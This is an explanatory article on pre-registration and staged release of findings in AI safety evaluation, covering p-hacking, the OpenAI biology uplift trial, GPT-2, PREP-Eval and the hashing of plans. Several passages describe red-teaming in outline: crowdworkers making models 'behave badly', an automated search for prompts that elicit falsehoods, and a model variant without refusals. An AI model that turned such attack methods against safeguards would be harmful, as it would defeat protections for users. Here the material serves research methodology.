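# Pre-registration and staged release of findings in AI safety evaluation

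## Two weaknesses of safety evaluations and the origins of the two norms

Pre-registration and staged release are two norms that researchers have proposed for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems for danger. Pre-registration means making a time-stamped record of a study's questions, methods and analysis before anyone collects or sees the data. Staged release means sharing the most exploitable findings first, or only, with people who can act on them, and publishing the rest. Medicine and psychology used pre-registration well before AI did, and the practice of holding back dangerous findings began earlier in biology and computer security. Both norms are new to AI safety. Most of the detailed schemes date from 2025 and 2026, and most are still proposals or early trials.

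Pre-registration and staged release address separate problems. Evaluators who choose their analysis after seeing the results can make the findings look more alarming or more reassuring. A successful test can also produce instructions for causing harm.

### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has a dangerous ability, behaves harmfully, or drops its safeguards when someone pushes it to. In the simplest kind, often called a benchmark, the evaluator gives a model a fixed list of questions and scores the answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Only about a third of the answers to the sycophancy questions were free of sycophancy.

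In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as an email account or a command line, and a job that takes many steps, and the evaluator scores what it does. The job might be openly malicious, in which case the evaluator checks whether the model carries it out. Gringras cites Agent-SafetyBench, which contains 2,000 test cases. None of the 16 models its makers tested scored above 60% for safety.

In red-teaming, people attack a model to see what they can make it do. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with models built by the researchers' employer, the AI developer Anthropic. The workers were asked to make the AI "behave badly", on almost any subject, and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. They produced 38,961 attacks.

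A human trial measures how much more a person can do with the model than without it, which researchers call uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and half students. The trial randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Everyone worked through five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and human graders scored the answers without knowing which had AI help.

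The evaluator, meaning whoever runs the test, may be the developer, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, an outside organisation such as METR, which tests models before their release, or an academic with a modest budget. Some developers have set thresholds, levels of ability or risk at which they have said they will act, for example by adding safeguards. OpenAI meant its biology trial as a possible "tripwire" of this sort. Governments have also begun to rely on evaluations. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, notes that several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act depend on them, that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must run state-of-the-art evaluations for systemic risk, and that a Chinese standards committee has published safety assessment requirements for companies that develop generative AI.

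Developers often evaluate their own models and have an interest in good results. Carro and colleagues describe how a company could make its model look better by reporting only the benchmarks on which the model does well, testing it on material it saw in training, comparing it with weak rivals, or choosing the most favorable metric. They found that recent system cards, the documents that large developers publish alongside new models, contained very little about why the developer chose those benchmarks or whether it had run others and left them out. Without this information, outsiders can't check whether a developer cheated, though its absence doesn't prove that any did.

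### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

An evaluation seldom has only one defensible result. Gringras listed 29 points in a single study where a researcher could have chosen differently, and varying the choices at just nine of them produced 384 versions of the analysis.

Some of these choices greatly affect the results. When Gringras removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions but kept the questions otherwise the same, measured safety shifted by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On a test of social bias, a model that scored 90% could score 99% without being any safer. The two formats need different scoring methods, and the gap comes from the measurement. The scoring rule alone could distort the results as much. If Gringras had detected refusals by searching for keywords instead of having another model judge the answers, four of five exploratory findings would have been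 spurious, reversed, or overstated.

The red-teaming results of Ganguli and colleagues also depend on the measure used. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear link between a model's size and how easily it could be attacked. But the models that Anthropic had trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got bigger, according to an automatic harmlessness score. The researchers published both results. A lab that wanted a favorable result could have published only the harmlessness score, and readers would not have known that the attackers' ratings differed.

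The statistics of this are simple enough to work through. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as striking as the one observed if there were in fact no effect. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value falls below 0.05. A *false positive* is a significant result where no real effect exists, and at that bar a single honest test of a non-existent effect will produce one 5% of the time. Now suppose that the researcher looks twenty times, at twenty different measures or subgroups. Each look has a 95% chance of raising no false alarm. If the looks are independent, the chance that all twenty stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, which is about 0.36, and so the chance of at least one false alarm is

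1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The researcher can then publish the one and forget the other nineteen. (Repeated analyses of the same data overlap, so in practice the figure is usually somewhat lower, but it still climbs with the number of looks.)

Scientists call this p-hacking, which means adjusting the analysis until the result is statistically significant. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, describe the case of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, famous for findings such as that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often split and reanalysed its data until it found something significant. Journals retracted eighteen of its papers, and Wansink resigned. Thomas and colleagues warn that language models make p-hacking much easier, because a researcher can reword a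 prompt or change a setting and immediately rerun the whole experiment. A reader who repeats the published set-up may even get the same result, because the researcher chose that set-up for the result it gave.

### How the same freedom hides a danger

Wansink found effects that did not exist. A safety evaluator has at least as much reason to worry about false negatives, in which the test misses a real danger. The usual remedy for p-hacking makes false negatives more likely.

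With the Bonferroni correction, the researcher divides the 5% threshold by the number of looks, so with twenty looks each one must meet a threshold of 0.25%. This brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to just under 5%, but it also makes the test less sensitive. A study large enough to detect a real effect four times in five with a single test would detect it only about four times in ten at the stricter threshold.

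OpenAI's biology trial led to a public dispute over this. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy, on a ten-point scale, than experts with only the internet; for students the difference was 0.25 points. OpenAI measured accuracy and four other outcomes on five tasks in two groups of people, which allows fifty comparisons. If the correction covered all fifty, each needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. None of the differences met the corrected threshold, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, with no correction.

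Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought the footnote mattered more than the headline result. He argued that the Bonferroni correction exists to restrain researchers who test many hypotheses in search of a significant result, whereas this study had one obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate. On that view, OpenAI had done the reverse of p-hacking, probably by accident, and had under-reported a risk.

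Marcus has a strong case on the main point, but the supporting evidence is weaker. Marcus observed that experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks and compared this to five coin flips all landing tails, a 1-in-32 event, but the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. Marcus also singled out the formulation task, where 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a worrying score against 1 of 25 without. With five successes in all, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time, and Marcus picked that task after seeing the table, so this critique also involved choosing among the results. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, confirmed that statistical significance depended on the correction, and added that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants.

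A dated record naming the deciding test in advance would have settled which reading counted, and Marcus asked for a larger follow-up with "a single preregistered test". OpenAI conceded part of the point in its write-up, noting that modern statistical methods mostly guard against false positives, while in tests for dangerous abilities false negatives may do far more harm. Pre-registration can't determine which error is worse, but it can stop an evaluator from deciding that after learning which answer is more convenient.

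### Tests that produce dangerous material

The biology trial also shows how a careful evaluation becomes a hazard. To test whether people can plan a biological attack, evaluators have to write realistic tasks and a grading guide that describes correct answers. Such a guide is close to a manual for an attack. OpenAI withheld most of the tasks and the guide, citing information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information.

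The precautions went beyond omitting an appendix. Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that designed the tasks, built each one around a different organism and process so that no participant could combine the answers into a working plan. Participants passed criminal background checks and signed confidentiality agreements. Experts worked under supervision and without their phones. Some had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

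Secrecy also weakened the science. OpenAI deliberately limited the study to 100 people because each participant would spend an afternoon learning about biological threats. A study that small could detect only very large effects, which is partly why its result was open to argument.

Red-teaming raises the problem more directly, because it produces a list of attacks, and the valuable ones are those that worked. Ganguli and colleagues saw that their 38,961 conversations could help others build filters and safer models, but also that someone could use them to train a deliberately harmful model or to find a weakness in a system already in public use.

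### Where pre-registration came from

Drug companies were tempted to report results selectively long before AI companies were. According to Carro and colleagues, the incentive to show that a drug worked created a culture in which evidence of side effects, or of no effect at all, often went unreported. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan, and obtain a regulator's approval, before the trial begins.

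Psychologists turned to preregistration after many surprising findings in their field failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) draws on methodological papers from 2011 to 2018, including one by Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken that supplied the phrase "garden of forking paths" for the many defensible ways to analyze a dataset. A researcher can choose one of these in good faith and still get a false positive. Many journals and funders in psychology and other sciences now require or reward a plan made in advance, and Carro and colleagues credit such rules with reducing false positives.

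The psychologists' version of pre-registration allows unplanned analysis, but asks researchers to separate confirmatory analysis, which they fixed beforehand to test a stated claim, from exploratory analysis, which they thought of after looking at the data. The interesting findings often come from exploration. In a study of AI and biological attack planning by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, the researchers noticed part-way through that some of their teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safeguards. They added a group with long experience of language models, which scored almost twice as well as the corresponding teams, Walsh reports. RAND concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a chatbot. No plan written beforehand would have included that group, so readers only need to be told that it was added late.

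A researcher submits the plan to a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which records the date. Some also add a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, so anyone who has the file and its original hash can check whether the file has been altered. The archive for *PROMPT* (2026), a registered study of prompts for medical AI, includes hashes of a standard type called SHA-256 alongside its prompts, answer keys and analysis scripts. A hash cannot show whether the original plan was sensible.

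AI safety research has been slow to adopt any of this. Gringras, whose own main study was pre-registered, describes the practice as "virtually non-existent" in the field. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that red-teamers fix their harm categories, sampling and decision criteria before anyone decides whether to release the model, but no general rule yet requires evaluators to do so.

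### The argument over openness in AI, 2018 to 2022

Staged release has a more contentious history than pre-registration because it conflicted with AI researchers' practice of sharing papers, code and data freely. They were proud of that openness, and many regarded restrictions as bad manners or worse.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how criminals and hostile states might use AI. Twenty-six researchers published the report in February 2018, following a workshop at Oxford the year before. It proposed that the field reconsider its openness. It suggested assessing risk before publication in areas of special concern and borrowing responsible disclosure from computer security, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the world. The report offered these as ideas to explore, and no institution backed them.

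The discussion became a dispute a year later, in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating system, and declined to release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It published the research paper with a smaller version of the model. Some researchers welcomed the caution, but others were scathing. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to get press attention. OpenAI released the full model about eight months after the announcement, completing the staged release.

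People still cite GPT-2 as the founding case of staged release in AI, but it is easy to draw the wrong lesson from it because OpenAI staged the release of a model, not of findings. The paper describing the work came out at the start. In safety evaluation, the findings to be staged might include an attack that defeats a safeguard, the grading guide for a weapons question, or a transcript in which a model explained too much. A developer can release a weaker model first and watch what people do with it, but a working attack has no equivalent smaller version. Its finder can still describe it in general terms and withhold the details.

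Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, pointed out that the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, contained both sides of the 2019 dispute. One principle asked researchers to restrict dissemination where misuse would endanger public health or safety, and another asked that AI research stay open to all. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about three things. People differed over the risks, since secrecy also carries risks, above all that a few rich laboratories and nations end up in control. They differed over whether withholding research works, since another group may soon build the same thing, although a delay can still allow time to prepare defences. They also differed over how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive, and so over whether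 it was worth setting up procedures early for restricting publication.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also broke "release" into what is shared, when, and with whom, which allows many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They noted that researchers already used such options, since few laboratories had ever published everything needed to run or copy their systems, often for practical or commercial reasons. But the field had no agreed process for choosing among these options, and without one a laboratory could cite the risk of misuse simply to keep its advances to itself.

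*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from September and October 2019 of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 replied. Despite the critics' hostility, 59% agreed that institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning serious discussion of the ethical implications before a paper comes out, though only 20% agreed strongly. About 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while 22% said the same of the trained model.

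Most respondents wanted ideas to be shared openly but were relaxed about whether artefacts were, roughly the distinction OpenAI had made with GPT-2. The survey is limited as evidence for anything later. Five in six of those invited did not answer, those who did were more likely to work in universities, and the questions concerned machine learning research in general, not the results of safety tests. Zhang and colleagues pre-registered their analysis and withheld individual answers because readers might have identified people in such a small profession. They also report that in 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, required authors to submit impact statements and rejected four papers on ethical grounds, an early case of review with consequences.

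The question arose for safety findings in 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues had to decide what to do with their red-teaming data. They looked for guidance and reported that the research community "lacks shared norms and best practices" for releasing such findings. They wrote out the arguments for and against release, consulted some academics and people from three companies that were deploying language models, and removed what looked like personal information. They then published the dataset, believing that the benefits outweighed the harm. But they were uneasy about having made the choice "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such decisions. They worried at least as much that findings would go unshared, since red-teaming embarrasses the company whose model fails, which gives most organisations strong reasons to share nothing.

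Evaluators have since improvised. In 2024, OpenAI decided for itself which parts of its biology trial to withhold. A later trial brought in outsiders and combined the two norms. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes this eight-week trial in a Massachusetts laboratory, in which novices attempted bench work with either AI models or only the internet. The researchers pre-registered the trial, then registered the statistical plan after it had started but before anyone could see which participants had had AI help. A board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two funders each had a seat on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The AI models gave the novices no clear advantage. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed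 the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the mid-2025 models had frequently given wrong advice and that models from 2026 did better.

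## How an evaluation is pre-registered

PREP-Eval, a protocol proposed by Carro and colleagues, gives the most detailed instructions for pre-registering an AI evaluation. They hope regulators, journals and companies will adopt it. Others had already recommended pre-registration, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2024 that it used it in its own work, but Carro and colleagues found that none of them gave much detail on how to do it.

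### The six phases of PREP-Eval

PREP-Eval's structure comes from CRISP-DM, a protocol from the late 1990s that data-mining teams still use to plan projects. PREP-Eval has six phases, divided into numbered steps with a checklist for each. Evaluators complete the first three phases before they collect any data.

In phase 1 the evaluators write down who needs the evaluation and why, turn that purpose into something measurable with a criterion for success, and list their budget, staff, access to the model and likely problems. In phase 2 they survey the available methods, choose one, and specify how they will analyse the data. Carro and colleagues want a better reason for the choice than a benchmark's popularity. In phase 3 the evaluators turn all this into a project plan. At step 3.2 they remove anything sensitive or irrelevant, such as the names of team members, and register the evaluation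 by submitting the text of the first two phases and the plan to a repository that records the time.

Phases 4 and 5 are data collection and analysis. Phase 6 covers the conclusions and ends at step 6.4, when the evaluators file a final report beside the original registration. The report lists and explains every departure from the plan, and readers can compare the two documents to see what changed. Carro and colleagues call the two filings, at steps 3.2 and 6.4, the "desirable minimum".

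PREP-Eval does not penalize a departure from the plan if the evaluators explain it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a comparison of ways to write prompts for a language model, registered a stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". The researchers recorded one and dropped the planned verdicts for that whole study. The strictness is admirable, but it gives a less scrupulous team a reason to leave small deviations unrecorded.

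Evaluators can make the registration public or lodge it privately with a trusted third party or a review board. The Open Science Framework also lets researchers hide a registration until they choose to release it. Privacy makes sense for a test of dangerous abilities, because a public plan might describe weapons tasks or let a developer train its model on the test. But a private record reassures only the people who can see it, unless the evaluator reveals the plan later. Carro and colleagues leave open who would receive and manage the registrations, and how they would deal with information hazards.

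To illustrate the protocol, Carro and colleagues applied it retrospectively to a 2023 red-teaming project in which Stephen Casper and colleagues built a program to find prompts that made GPT-3 produce false statements. The reconstructed plan required the share of false completions to rise from about 30% to above 70% and the prompts to be reasonably diverse. The program reached 74%, but its prompts were mostly about American politics and Russia. Because the team had no measure of diversity, nobody could tell whether the prompts met that requirement. Writing a registration would probably have exposed the gap in time to choose a measure.

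The first criterion is also weaker than it looks. The 74% came from 100 prompts, and Carro and colleagues point out that it is given without a margin of error. A standard calculation gives a range of about 65% to 83%, so the true rate could have been below the 70% target. Carro and colleagues had already seen the published results when they wrote the plan, so a reader can't tell whether anyone had thought of 70% as the target before the 74% was known.

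### What the plan must fix when the subject is an AI model

A psychologist's registration covers the hypotheses, sample, outcome measures, exclusions and analysis. An AI evaluator has to fix all of these and a good deal more. Michelle Vaccaro of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provides a template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a position paper accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. She designed it for behavioural experiments in which models play economic games or face moral dilemmas as human volunteers would, but safety evaluators make most of the same choices.

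In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a developer's new model refuses dangerous requests less often than the old one, and plans to send both models the same 400 requests. The table shows what the evaluator would specify in the registration.

| Item | What the invented plan fixes | What the evaluator could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version of each model; the test stops if the provider supplies a different one | Switch versions after seeing early results |
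| Prompts | The full text of the 400 requests and of any standing instructions to the model | Reword requests until the model refuses more, or less |
| Sampling settings | The degree of randomness in the answers and their maximum length | Report the setting with the preferred result |
| Tools | No web search and no ability to run code | Add or remove tools to change what the model can do |
| Attempts | One answer per request; a second try only after a technical failure | Count the best or the worst of several answers |
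| Automated grader | A named version of a third model, with its instructions, sorts answers into refusals, partial answers and full answers | Change the grader or its instructions |
| Refusals and malformed answers | Only an outright refusal counts as a refusal; the evaluator drops and reports any request that twice produces garbled text | Decide case by case what counts |

Vaccaro asks for the model's exact version and the date of access, because a provider can change a model without changing its everyday name. For a model that anyone can download, she asks for a hash of the file instead. She also wants prompts word for word, since small changes in wording or layout can change a model's behaviour.

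The sampling settings matter because a model picks its words partly by chance. The main setting, temperature, controls how much. Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five starting points for the random numbers at each temperature. This gave twenty versions of the test for each model and 70,080 answers in total. Without a registered plan, an evaluator with such data could report any of the twenty refusal rates for each model.

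The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model complies with a certain request 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Its developer could accurately report a failure rate of 10% per attempt, while a critic could accurately report 65% over ten attempts. Similarly, in tests of ability, tight limits on time, tools or answer length can make a model appear to lack a dangerous skill that it has.

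Most large evaluations use a model as the grader because people can't read so many answers. A different way of grading can reverse a finding, as Gringras's refusal scores showed. Vaccaro's template covers the grader's version, its instructions and how to handle disagreements between graders. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used two graders from different companies to mark models' reasoning about imaginary worlds with altered laws of physics. Under the registered plan, if the graders disagreed on more than 25% of answers for any of these worlds, a person would settle every disputed case.

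Refusals also need their own rule. A researcher might reasonably retry or exclude them when testing ability, but an evaluator testing safeguards wants to count them. The template by Thomas and colleagues requires a definition of a valid answer, a procedure for invalid ones (for example, one rerun and then exclusion), and a proportion of invalid answers above which the researcher abandons the model.

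For red-teaming, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* adds the failure rate that the test should be able to detect. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand requests has about a one-in-three chance of doing so in a run of 400. The evaluator would need about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. Readers therefore learn little from a report of no failures unless they know how rare a failure the test could have found.

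Vaccaro demonstrated the combined effect of these choices in an experiment that was not about safety. She tested nine models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an earlier number pull a later estimate towards it. She varied the instructions, the questions, the way the number appeared and the treatment of outliers, which produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the index she used. The models' scores ranged from below zero, which indicates the reverse of anchoring, to above 1. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present them as a check on the result. Her template therefore requires researchers to list every model and prompt they will use for such a check, and to report all of them.

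### Earlier trials of the prompts

Most evaluators will have tried several prompts before they register, since hardly anyone writes a good one at the first attempt. Vaccaro's template requires them to disclose how many versions they tried, on which models, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. She doesn't regard fifteen trial prompts as misconduct, but the researcher may have registered the sixteenth because it gave the result they expected, and readers should know that when they judge how surprising the final result is.

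PREP-Eval instead places pilot tests after registration, at step 4.1, and has evaluators document any changes they make as a result. This keeps their original intentions on record but gives them more deviations to explain. Vaccaro's order produces a better plan, but the reader has to trust the researcher's account of how it was developed.

Vaccaro's template also includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher could still run the study first and register the plan after seeing a result they like. This would take weeks with human volunteers and leave payment records and ethics forms behind, but it takes minutes with a language model. The economist John Horton and his co-authors have argued that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is hard to see what pre-registration would add. Vaccaro argues that pre-registration matters most for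 cheap experiments, because cost no longer restrains the researcher. She accepts that people can lie on the form, but hopes that a dated statement makes lying riskier.

Thomas and colleagues answer the sceptics more neatly by proposing that researchers register a study of a model that does not exist yet. The researcher refines the procedure on current models, registers it with a description of the future models that would qualify, and runs the study on the first one to appear. The description must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release counts. On 25 March 2026, Thomas and colleagues registered such a study for mid-tier conversational models from four companies, excluding small and special-purpose versions. The first model to qualify was Grok 4.20.

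This works well for research on language models in general, but a safety evaluator usually has to judge one particular model and can't wait for the next. The same logic could still help an outside evaluator who gets access to an unreleased model on a known date, because a plan registered before that date can't have drawn on the model's answers.

### The invented evaluation, with its result

Suppose the evaluator runs the 400 requests and no answer is garbled. The old model refuses 360 of them, or 90%, and the new one refuses 336, or 84%. Under the registered rule, a fall is "material" only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above 5 percentage points.

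The interval is a range of values for the true difference that fit the data reasonably well. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the usual formula gives the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance from one such test to another:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 400 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 400) ≈ 0.0237

or 2.37 points. The interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed fall of 6 points, so from about 1.4 to 10.6. Its lower end is below 5, and the registered verdict is "not established".

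(Both models answered the same requests, so the samples aren't really independent, and a careful plan would specify a paired analysis. Here it would make no difference. Even the most favourable pattern of paired answers gives an interval of about 3.7 to 8.3.)

An analyst who chose the analysis after seeing the results could report a much stronger conclusion than "not established". To raise the alarm, the analyst could compare the fall with zero instead of with 5 points, get a p-value of about 0.01, and call the new model "significantly less safe". The analyst could also write that "unsafe responses increased by 60%", because the number of requests that the models failed to refuse rose from 40 to 64. If the requests came in ten categories of 40, one category might show a fall from 37 refusals to 26. The interval for that category alone is roughly 11 to 44 points, so the fall would count as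 material under the registered rule if the analyst didn't mention the other nine categories.

An analyst can make the result look reassuring just as easily. Suppose that 8 of the old model's 40 failures and 20 of the new model's 64 were partial answers that gave some general information and a warning. If partial answers count as refusals, the refusal rates become 92% and 89%. The interval for the difference then runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the analyst can report "no significant change in refusals". The change is even defensible, since a vague answer with a warning may help nobody.

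All of these statements would be accurate, and an evaluator with a registered rule can still publish them as exploratory findings. The verdict remains "not established", however, and readers can see that the evaluator chose the other comparisons later.

The rule in this example is not very good, however. With 400 requests per model, the fall would count as material only if the new model refused 80% or fewer, so an observed drop of nine points would not count. If the refusal rates stayed at 90% and 84%, the evaluator would need about 8,600 requests per model to establish that the fall exceeded five points. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could register this rule and follow it honestly. Registration lets a critic do this arithmetic before the results are in, provided that the critic can see the plan.

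"Not established" doesn't mean that the new model is as safe as the old one. To claim that, the evaluator would need a second rule, an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference they will treat as negligible. Gringras registered a margin of 2 points either way when comparing models on their own with models inside scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work. Two kinds of scaffold lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average. With more than 60,000 scored answers, even this small drop was statistically significant, but it fell within the margin, so Gringras counted them as equivalent to no scaffold. The invented interval of 1.4 to 10.6 points would also fail the equivalence test, so the evaluator has shown neither a material fall in safety nor the absence of one. A developer's risk thresholds would have to specify what happens next.

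### Locking the plan with a hash

A public registry dates the plan and stores it, but some researchers lock the plan themselves, in the same repository as their code. Zhang's plans contained the predictions, the criteria for passing, the prompts and the grading programs. Zhang wrote each file's hash into its own header and tagged that version in git, which records the history of files. Whenever anyone tried to save a change to the project, an automatic check recomputed the hash and rejected the change if the hash no longer matched the one in the header. To correct a real mistake, Zhang would issue a new version with its own hash, leave the old version in place, and flag the deviation in any results that relied on the new one. The testing program also checked the model's identity after every answer and stopped if it was the wrong model.

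A matching hash does not show whether the plan came before the data. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tests whether coding assistants drift out of character in long sessions, published hashes for 15 planning documents and acknowledges this limit. Its evidence for the order is the date written at the top of each document, and two of the 15 were still drafts awaiting a signature.

*LuthorSQL* (2026), which describes a system that turns questions into database queries, shows why a researcher's own dates are weak evidence that a plan came before the results. Its plans were private files dated by the project's own records. The registration for one experiment first appeared in those records together with its results. Another plan was recorded at 00:12 and its first result at 00:19. With a gap that short, readers have to take the researchers' word for which came first. The team says it will use an outside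 registry in future.

Automatic safeguards can also fail because nobody turns them on. For *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a study of how to shrink language models, the researchers designed a program to block publication of any paper without an earlier registration. They later found no evidence that it had ever been connected. They relied instead on git's timestamps, which they call immutable, but git normally takes the time from the user's own computer, and the user can set it to anything.

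The plan's date should come from a source that the researcher doesn't control. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), a randomised study of how models turn written theories into programs, used two time-stamping methods: RFC 3161, a standard for dated digital certificates, and OpenTimestamps, a public time-stamping service. The researchers time-stamped the plan before they generated the random assignments, and later published it unaltered, including three statements that had become outdated. An ordinary submission to a public registry gives much the same assurance and takes less work.

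### Registering the design before the test exists

The people who build a benchmark decide what it should measure, which questions to write and which to discard. They can be as selective about these decisions as evaluators can be about how they run the test, but a plan for running a test usually doesn't cover them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, sorted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on good practice in AI evaluation into a framework for reporting. The framework includes pre-registration at the design stage, separate from the protocol that evaluators settle before a run. Before building a test, a team would record what the test is meant to measure and why its questions should measure that.

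Gringras's original registration included a set of questions meant to measure sycophancy. Gringras then realised that they tested factual recall, which is not a safety property, and filed an addendum with a proper sycophancy benchmark. The old questions stayed in the study as a comparison. Registering the run could not have prevented the error, because the fault was in the questions. A written argument for why they measured sycophancy might have exposed the error sooner, particularly if someone else had read it.

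Evaluation Cards is also a working website that collects published results. Reuel and colleagues limited it to the kinds of information that are likely to appear in published documents, and left commitments made before a run to separate pre-registration systems that a card can link to, because evaluators have rarely filled in long forms. The results they collected, which covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, support this reasoning. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that a reader would need to repeat the test. Many evaluators don't publish these details even afterwards, when doing so takes almost no effort, so getting them to commit to the details in advance will be harder.

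### Registered reports and a registry for null results

With ordinary pre-registration, a researcher can register a study, get a dull result and never publish it. Registered reports, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, are meant to prevent this. The researcher submits the question and methods before collecting data. Reviewers criticise the plan, the researcher revises it, and the journal agrees in principle to publish whatever the study finds. Once the results are in, the reviewers check that the researcher followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data, but they can't reject the paper because it found nothing.

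The review also makes it harder to register a study that has already happened. Carro and colleagues note that even a small compulsory change to the plan can prevent this. A researcher who secretly has the data already can't add a condition to an experiment that is over. (With a language model the researcher could rerun the whole thing, but would then have to accept the new results.)

Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require pre-registration for experiments with AI agents, with registered reports as one model. At the least, she thinks, they should ask authors whether they pre-registered and, if not, why not. Her template also lets researchers work in stages by registering a first step and a rule for what follows. For example, researchers might commit to giving the model 500 more tokens (word fragments) of context if it gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right.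 The plan can then adapt to the model, but only in ways the researchers wrote down beforehand. Most of the evidence on whether registration changes what researchers find comes from other fields.

Aaron Scher's LessWrong post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a registry linked to a journal that would deliberately accept null results. Ideally, anyone who registered a plan would be guaranteed publication. Researchers could then avoid repeating each other's failures, and automated researchers might one day learn from thousands of small negative results that no person would have time to read.

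Most of the post is about why this might not work. A failed experiment is informative only if the people who ran it were competent, so the registry would need reviewers, and good reviewers' time may be better spent on other work. The registry would also lack private research. Writing up a failure takes effort, and few people will do it for a journal that their colleagues don't respect. Scher concluded that the registry was probably not a good idea, and suggested more modest steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public support from well-known researchers.

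One of Scher's worries is that a registry that guarantees publication may commit a researcher to publishing something harmful. If the registry allows exceptions, a registered study that is never published may itself be a clue that the researcher found something harmful. A registry for safety evaluations would therefore need to keep some entries private. The private registration that Carro and colleagues allow would partly meet this need, because a review board with both the plan and the result could check that the evaluator had reported the finding to someone, without the public learning that the study existed.

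## Evidence that pre-registration changes results

The most striking evidence comes from heart medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed all 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure a trial is meant to test. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did.

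ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000, and researchers increasingly had to declare their primary outcome there before they knew the results. A heart trial may record deaths, strokes, heart attacks, blood pressure and cholesterol. Before registration, researchers who found no effect on deaths could present cholesterol as the main result, and few readers would have known.

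This explanation fits the numbers, but other things changed over the same decades. Doctors treated heart patients much better in 2005 than in 1975, so a new drug had less room to improve on ordinary care, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations. Later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo, and industry funding made no difference to the chance of a positive result. But nobody randomly assigned trials to be registered or not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

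### Registered and unregistered psychology papers

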